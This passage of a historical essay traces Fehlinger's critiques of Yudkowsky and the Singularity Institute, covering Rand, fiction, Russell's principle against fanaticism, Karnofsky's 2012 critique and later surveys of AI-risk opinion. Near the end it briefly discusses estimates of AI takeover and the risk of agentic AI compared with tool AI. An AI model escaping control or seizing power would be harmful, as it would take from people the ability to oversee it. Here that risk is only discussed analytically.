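Fehlinger also gave a historical explanation for how enthusiasts pictured AI. He warned "Utilitarian" not to underestimate how far Objectivism, Rand's philosophy of reason and self-interest, "permeates and distorts" naive talk about AI. He said the same of science fiction, and even of Dianetics, the mental therapy that L. Ron Hubbard later developed into Scientology. He thought Dianetics had reached the enthusiasts through novelists such as A. E. van Vogt.

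Fehlinger's best evidence was an interview that the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss had given to a website for Rand's admirers. Voss said that Rand's theory of knowledge "inspired crucial aspects of my theory of intelligence", especially her account of concepts and context. He also said she was wrong about consciousness. Rand held that choices have no prior causes, which would rule out human-level intelligence in a deterministic machine, and Voss had spent several months working out a way around this problem.

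This is direct testimony that Rand influenced Voss, but it also shows him correcting her. To show that her influence had distorted his thinking about AI, Fehlinger needed to identify a mistake Voss had inherited from her, and he didn't. "Utilitarian" replied that he already knew about Voss's "Objectivist silliness", and had said earlier that he didn't share the ideology. Attacks on it therefore had little to do with his reasons for taking AI seriously.

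The dates are a problem for the suggestion about van Vogt. He did take up Dianetics, but his best-known stories of superior minds, *Slan* and *The World of Null-A*, appeared before Hubbard launched it in 1950.

Fehlinger's literary example was *The Golden Transcendence*, a novel by John C. Wright about machine minds called Sophotechs. A Sophotech grasps an entire body of thought at once, and a single error or ambiguity brings the whole to a halt. It cannot hold contradictory ideas, deceive itself or put its own survival before its judgement. This resembles Rand's ideal of a mind free of contradictions. But the novel came out in 2003, five years after Yudkowsky first announced his design, so although it can illustrate a shared picture of AI, it can't have been the source of his.

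Yudkowsky's plan did not describe anything like a Sophotech either. He thought a mind would require an enormous amount of original programming, and he criticized earlier researchers for hoping to build one from a few simple principles. His seed AI would start out crude, and volunteers would test and debug its basic architecture.

Another passage of the plan suits Fehlinger's argument better, though he didn't use it. Yudkowsky imagined people he called Zetetics, who would watch their own thoughts on a brain scanner and learn to stop rationalizing. They might be so hard to corrupt that a desperate government would trust them with dangerous technology, though he gave this only "a fringe probability". He added that his own effective intelligence had taken "a big jump" when he learned to notice the feeling of rationalizing. Dianetics also promised to raise intelligence by clearing away irrational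 reactions. This likeness is closer than anything in Wright, but Yudkowsky could have had the idea without Hubbard.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have since made a better documented argument about ancestry, tracing the race to build human-level AI partly to a "bundle" of seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and rationalism. Nothing suggests that they drew on Fehlinger. In the interview with Sirius, Torres said that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had attended many of the transhumanists' conferences, and that his co-founder Shane Legg had received $100,000 from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. Such connections are easier to check than a resemblance between a novel and a theory. Torres was less sure how many people in Silicon Valley shared the whole outlook, but had a "strong suspicion" that most of them had absorbed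 parts of it. Like Fehlinger's argument, this one helps explain how people came to their beliefs about AI but doesn't settle whether those beliefs are right.

### Fiction as evidence

In the remark that Carrico quoted in January 2008, Fehlinger also detected "a bit of sour grapes" in the futurists' turn against science fiction, because the leading novelists had not taken the futurists as seriously as they expected. He had made a related point in the Chicago thread, where he praised Bruce Sterling, William Gibson, Greg Egan and Vernor Vinge for using transhumanist ideas while staying sceptical of their more excited fans.

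An unsigned commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, replied by pointing to his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Carrico answered only with a joke about his self-importance. Yudkowsky argues in the essay that people who bring up *The Matrix* or *Terminator* in a discussion of AI are treating an invention as a precedent. Writers choose events that make a good story and don't assign them probabilities. Even someone who uses a film only to help imagine the future will tend to start from its plot and adjust too little, so one scenario gets attention without evidence to justify it. In the LessWrong discussion *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?*, a reader added availability bias, the tendency to think an event likely because examples come easily to mind.

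The essay makes a good case against using novels as forecasts. It also supports Fehlinger's argument, because if stories distort people's expectations in this way, enthusiasts who had read science fiction since childhood were as susceptible as anyone.

His charge that the futurists had reversed their position is less convincing, at least for Yudkowsky, who was both borrowing from fiction and criticizing its influence in his plan of 1999 and 2000. He complained there that some people would oppose the Singularity out of reflexes they had learned "from watching Star Trek", but he also opened his discussion of deadlines with a quotation from a Cordwainer Smith story and named an imagined brain-computer headband after Vinge. Much later, in the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that nonfiction conveys knowledge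 and fiction conveys experience. Carrico, who thought science fiction had always been more about the present than the future, could have accepted most of that.

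## Claims about AI, existential risk and the institutions

Diagnosing Yudkowsky and tracing the origins of his ideas could not settle whether advanced AI was dangerous. Fehlinger came closest to addressing that question in October 2007, when he argued with "Utilitarian" under one of Carrico's posts. The dispute began with Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which "Utilitarian" found convincing. Bostrom reasons that the future could hold an enormous number of people, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. "Utilitarian" said the argument led him to put less weight on near-term well-being than on the further future.

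### Russell's principle and expected value

Fehlinger answered that others were troubled by "the invitation to fanaticism" in such talk when it rested on "extremely, extremely dubious technological projections". He quoted a 1959 interview in which Woodrow Wyatt asked Bertrand Russell how an enthusiast can make certain he has not become a fanatic. Russell replied that he could not be certain, but could make it a principle to act only on what he thought probably true, and to hold back if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. He gave the example of burning heretics, which he said would have been good if the persecutors' theology had been completely true, but was bad if there was the slightest chance that it was false.

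"Utilitarian" rejected the distinction between acts and omissions, which the case for holding back depends on. If letting people die is as bad as killing them, he argued, then someone who doesn't spend his charitable money on oral rehydration therapy, a cheap and proven treatment for diarrhoea, is already like the man lighting the fire. He added that Russell's principle would forbid nearly all political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. It would also forbid gifts to malaria or cancer research for the same reason.

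That second reply defeats the principle as Russell worded it, but the principle can be repaired by applying it to the estimate of the odds. A campaigner can think it probably true that she has one chance in a hundred thousand, and act on that. The repaired principle allows long shots when the odds are well founded, and Fehlinger complained that the odds on AI were not. Russell's other clause, about disastrous mistakes, doesn't fit a donor well, because a donor's mistake would lose whatever good the money could have done elsewhere. It fits somebody who means to switch on a superintelligent machine much better. The Singularity Institute did mean to build one, so Fehlinger could have used this clause to make a stronger argument than he did.

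A hypothetical example shows how the two men's rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a donor can either save ten lives for certain with rehydration salts or fund research with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill six billion people. The research saves 6,000 lives on average, so a donor who goes by expected value (each outcome multiplied by its probability) funds it. A donor who backs only what will probably work buys the salts, because the research almost certainly achieves nothing. If the true chance is one in a billion, the research saves six lives on average, and both donors buy the salts. The break-even point is one in 600 million, and nobody in 2007 could have told a chance of one in a million from one in a billion.

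If the donor also counts, say, ten thousand trillion future people, the break-even point drops to one in a thousand trillion. Almost no amount of doubt about the technology could then change the answer, and in that case Fehlinger's worry about fanaticism seems fair.

"Utilitarian" had asked what "extremely, extremely" meant as a number because he wanted "to distinguish between disagreements about technology and values". Fehlinger asked what the point of a number would be, "except to provide a false sense of precision and certainty", and then offered his "fat zero" for the narrow case of an amateur's accident. He was right that a single figure would have been falsely precise, but even a very wide range would have helped, because without one nobody can tell what he thought the chance was. If both men had put the chance of dangerous AI within fifty years at around one in ten, their disagreement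 would have been about ethics.

Carrico also declined to discuss feasibility or dates because he was not yet persuaded that the advocates knew what "intelligent" meant. But he was bolder than Fehlinger. He put both the chance that AI would evolve from computer viruses and the chance that people would build it deliberately "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was a waste of time.

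### Fanaticism and Botswana

"Utilitarian" also said that moral behaviour would look fanatical to almost everyone even if existential risks were zero, and linked to a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they do. Fehlinger hoped there was "a significant distinction to be made" and returned to Russell, who defined fanaticism as thinking one matter so important that it outweighs everything else. Russell considered it decent to dislike cruelty to dogs, but fanatical to think no other cruelty was worth objecting to in comparison. He thought fanatics enjoyed the cosiness of a group and almost always hated those outside it, and he could think of no case where fanaticism had led to good actions.

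"Utilitarian" replied with the example of dividing a million dollars between the poor of Botswana and the poor of San Francisco. If the money would save a hundred times as many lives in Botswana, he would send all of it there. He knew most people would find this fanatical, but said it did not mean he valued San Franciscans less. He also said he hated no out-group, except perhaps the utilitarians who want to end all sentient life to prevent suffering.

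This is a good defence of giving everything to the best cause, since a million dollars will not come close to meeting the need in Botswana, but it is a weaker defence of Bostrom's conclusion. The donor to Botswana compares lives with lives, using evidence from treatments that doctors have tried. Bostrom's argument makes one concern outweigh every other by an astronomical factor, which is close to what Russell described, and the evidence about AI was much poorer.

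"Utilitarian" offered asteroids as a closer parallel to AI. He thought governments had put off serious spending on asteroid monitoring until they were more certain of the danger than they needed to be. The example shows that waiting until a claim meets Russell's standard of "probably true" can be foolish when investigating costs little and the loss would be enormous. But astronomers can count craters and calculate orbits. No comparable record existed for AI, so the example is a better argument for funding an investigation than for any particular estimate of the risk.

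### Better things to do

"Utilitarian" mainly wanted people cleverer than Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky to examine the problem. Fehlinger said "Utilitarian" might as well ask people cleverer than Tom Cruise to examine the Scientologists' case against psychiatry. He recalled that Rand had been annoyed that philosophers never took her seriously enough to discuss her, and he suspected that "the really smart people simply have better things to do."

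"Utilitarian" agreed that they did, and gave string theory, a Fields medal and becoming a billionaire as examples. He said these were better for them personally, "but not necessarily for society". He noted that many of the best medical researchers worked on HIV because it was well funded, and that the funding came from a movement started by a few people with personal reasons. If talent follows funding and prestige, its absence from an unfunded subject is weak evidence about the subject's merits. He did think the comparison with Rand was important, and said he would pay for a professional survey of AI researchers, like the ones climate scientists conducted for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

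In January 2008, in the thread under Carrico's post on science fiction, Fehlinger made the narrower claim that, as far as he knew, nobody with intellectual standing independent of the Singularity Institute had "corroborated any of Yudkowsky's ideas about AI". A commenter asked whether Goertzel would count before he became the Institute's director of research, or whether Bostrom would, who had published papers on superintelligence. The commenter conceded that these papers "don't mention Yudkowsky".

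Given that concession, Bostrom is not a counterexample. He took superintelligence seriously, but that did not confirm anyone's theory of how to build or control it. Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* while he was still independent, so he is an exception if praise counts as corroboration. But he disputed that the guarantees Yudkowsky wanted were possible, and his judgement of what was feasible was poor. He had estimated that $5 million would be enough to "create Singularity" from his own software. The estimate pained Fehlinger, and "Utilitarian" attributed it to "self-deception, salesmanship, or both". Fehlinger's hedged claim about corroboration held up well in 2008.

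### Karnofsky's critique

Four years later, Holden Karnofsky examined the Institute's case at length. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and people kept asking him to look at the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it and set out three main objections to its reasoning.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute builds a superintelligent AI, writes a formal argument that the AI's goals are safe, and has a hundred of the world's best qualified people check it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The proof could contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, or the AI's picture of the world could be flawed in a way that came to light too late. Cryptographers still make such errors regularly after decades of practice, and the Institute's plan allowed no experiments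 first. Russell's clause about disastrous mistakes therefore applies to the Institute itself.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out which route scores best and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, that a very intelligent program could too, and that this would be much safer. His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many specific events. Ordinary AI tools might transform the world first, or engineers might find in practice that making a program intelligent and making it helpful were the same task. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would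 turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

Karnofsky also wrote that the Institute's staff believed they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it, published little and avoided tests they might fail. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from the Institute, which had a budget of $541,080. His view of the Institute's endorsements was close to Fehlinger's claim of 2008. Supporters had named Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel to him as endorsers, but Karnofsky found no statement from either that agreed with the Institute's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed.

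Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the Institute's chance of success was tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim a reward so vast that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet. Yudkowsky had coined the name in the same month that Fehlinger and "Utilitarian" were arguing about fanaticism. Karnofsky noted that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the Institute also rejected the argument from tiny chances. Fehlinger's charge therefore fits some donors better than it fits the leader he had in mind.

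Karnofsky's criticisms did not depend on a theory of anyone's personality. He said he greatly enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing, thought the staff sincere, considered existential risk a promising cause for philanthropy and explained what would change his mind. Unlike Fehlinger's, his criticisms had an effect at the Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing. He and Yudkowsky posted replies that summer.

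The Institute changed its name to MIRI a few months later, handed over its annual conference and concentrated on mathematical research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of Karnofsky's work at GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about that research, and larger grants followed. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main line of work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By 2024 it had not built the AI it was founded to build, and had turned mostly to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence.

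### LessWrong, tool AI and the rich

Fehlinger does not mention MIRI or effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and career, in any known comment. In 2007, before the movement adopted that name, "Utilitarian" said that many of the Institute's supporters "just want to be very effective altruists". Fehlinger did not address the remark.

Some later comments may be Fehlinger's. Under a March 2012 post by Carrico, an unsigned commenter copied an exchange from a Reddit philosophy forum's discussion of a question-and-answer session with the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce. One user asked how anyone could create improved humans in a world short of resources and facing environmental collapse. Another, who admitted being unqualified to answer, replied that transhumanists think current human minds cannot solve the world's problems. The exchange resembles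 the old argument about priorities, but the commenter added no opinion.

The comments under Amor Mundi's *Advice to a Sad Robot Cultist* (2013) are more substantial. They are also unsigned, and only the long quotations and habitual winking emoticon suggest that Fehlinger wrote them. The commenter discussed LessWrong's slogan "Politics is the mind-killer", which Yudkowsky had adapted from a line about fear in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He conceded that Yudkowsky's essay of that title had "a soothingly reasonable tone" on its own, but thought members used the slogan to shut out discussion that did not suit the site's unspoken politics, which he hinted were libertarian. He pointed to a newspaper column in which a vice-president of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted Yudkowsky with approval. The column shows that a libertarian liked the phrase, but it reveals very little about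 how LessWrong used it. In the site's own 2012 survey, liberals and socialists together outnumbered libertarians.

The same commenter complained that "artificial intelligence" could mean whatever somebody was selling. He said people had expected HAL, the talking computer of *2001*, "and we got. . . Google". He was pleased that there was now "an official term" for AI like Google's, Karnofsky's "tool AI". He linked to a definition of the term but didn't discuss the critique it came from, which would have supported his argument far better than the joke did.

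The one firmly documented case from these years is *Competent Elites*, an essay by Yudkowsky that Fehlinger pointed out to Carrico at the end of 2015. In it, Yudkowsky recalls his shock on meeting the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, because he had read that venture capitalists were fools in business suits. He then describes a private gathering where about half the guests were chief executives. He had expected to be the youngest person there, and joked that his "child prodigy license" had expired. He found the guests visibly cleverer than most people, quick to understand and ready to adopt one another's suggestions. They also seemed happier and "more alive", which he suspected reporters found too horrible to print. He admitted that the sample was "incredibly cherry-picked".

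It is a thin basis for a view about elites, because Yudkowsky was judging competence by conversation, and executives and investors rise partly because they talk well. Carrico went much further in his objections. He called the essay an endorsement of "reactionary plutocratic superiority", thought its political implications "eventually genocidal", and suggested that Yudkowsky might be flattering Jurvetson in the hope of a donation. None of those words are Fehlinger's, and Carrico's post doesn't show whether Fehlinger found the essay sinister or merely silly.

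The Institute did depend on rich men. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) that it had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. "Utilitarian" had named Thiel in 2007 as the sort of backer who might make the Institute's mission feasible. This dependence is some reason to discount praise of investors by the Institute's best-known employee, but it doesn't prove he was insincere, and it has no bearing on his arguments about AI.

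### Nearly two decades later

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller eventually ran the kind of survey "Utilitarian" had wanted. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, many of the AI researchers surveyed gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs within ten to forty years. Bostrom was hardly neutral. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

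Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, by a blogger sympathetic to LessWrong, describes how the sceptics' reply had changed in the years between. At first they asked whether anyone believed in the danger besides "random Internet crackpots". After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern, they said that no real experts shared it. In 2023, however, many leading AI researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The same year Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in his essay *My Views on "Doom"*.

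Christiano wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013, so he is not quite the independent witness Fehlinger asked for. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, clearly meets that standard. Their warnings don't prove that a takeover is coming, but they undermine Fehlinger's suggestion that really able people had better things to do than examine the case. His argument was already weak in 2007, because he treated the experts' lack of interest as though they had looked and found nothing.

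Both sides have a mixed record on whether powerful AI was near. Yudkowsky had hoped to finish building it by 2010 and Goertzel thought a few million dollars would be enough, and Fehlinger was right to scoff at them. In July 2025, however, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and by late 2026 AI systems were doing original research. Carrico had put the chance of deliberately built AI near zero, which now looks like a very poor estimate. These developments don't affect Fehlinger's estimate of zero, which was for AI arising by accident over one Christmas. "Utilitarian", who had asked for "very wide error bars" on any forecast, did best.

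These systems take almost nothing from Yudkowsky's early designs for a hand-written seed AI. Engineers train large neural networks on huge amounts of text and correct their behaviour with further training, and nobody writes the resulting abilities or goals into the program by hand. Fehlinger was therefore right to have a low opinion of *Coding a Transhuman AI* as engineering. He was also right, in an earlier argument, to doubt that anyone would build intelligence out of explicit rules, although these networks are not trained by the selection among groups of neurons that Edelman described.

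Karnofsky's objections were also partly right. He correctly predicted that progress would come through experiment, and that the line between making a system capable and making it helpful would blur, since companies now use much the same training for both. But he was too hopeful about tools, because companies found that customers wanted software that acts for them, so they built agents.
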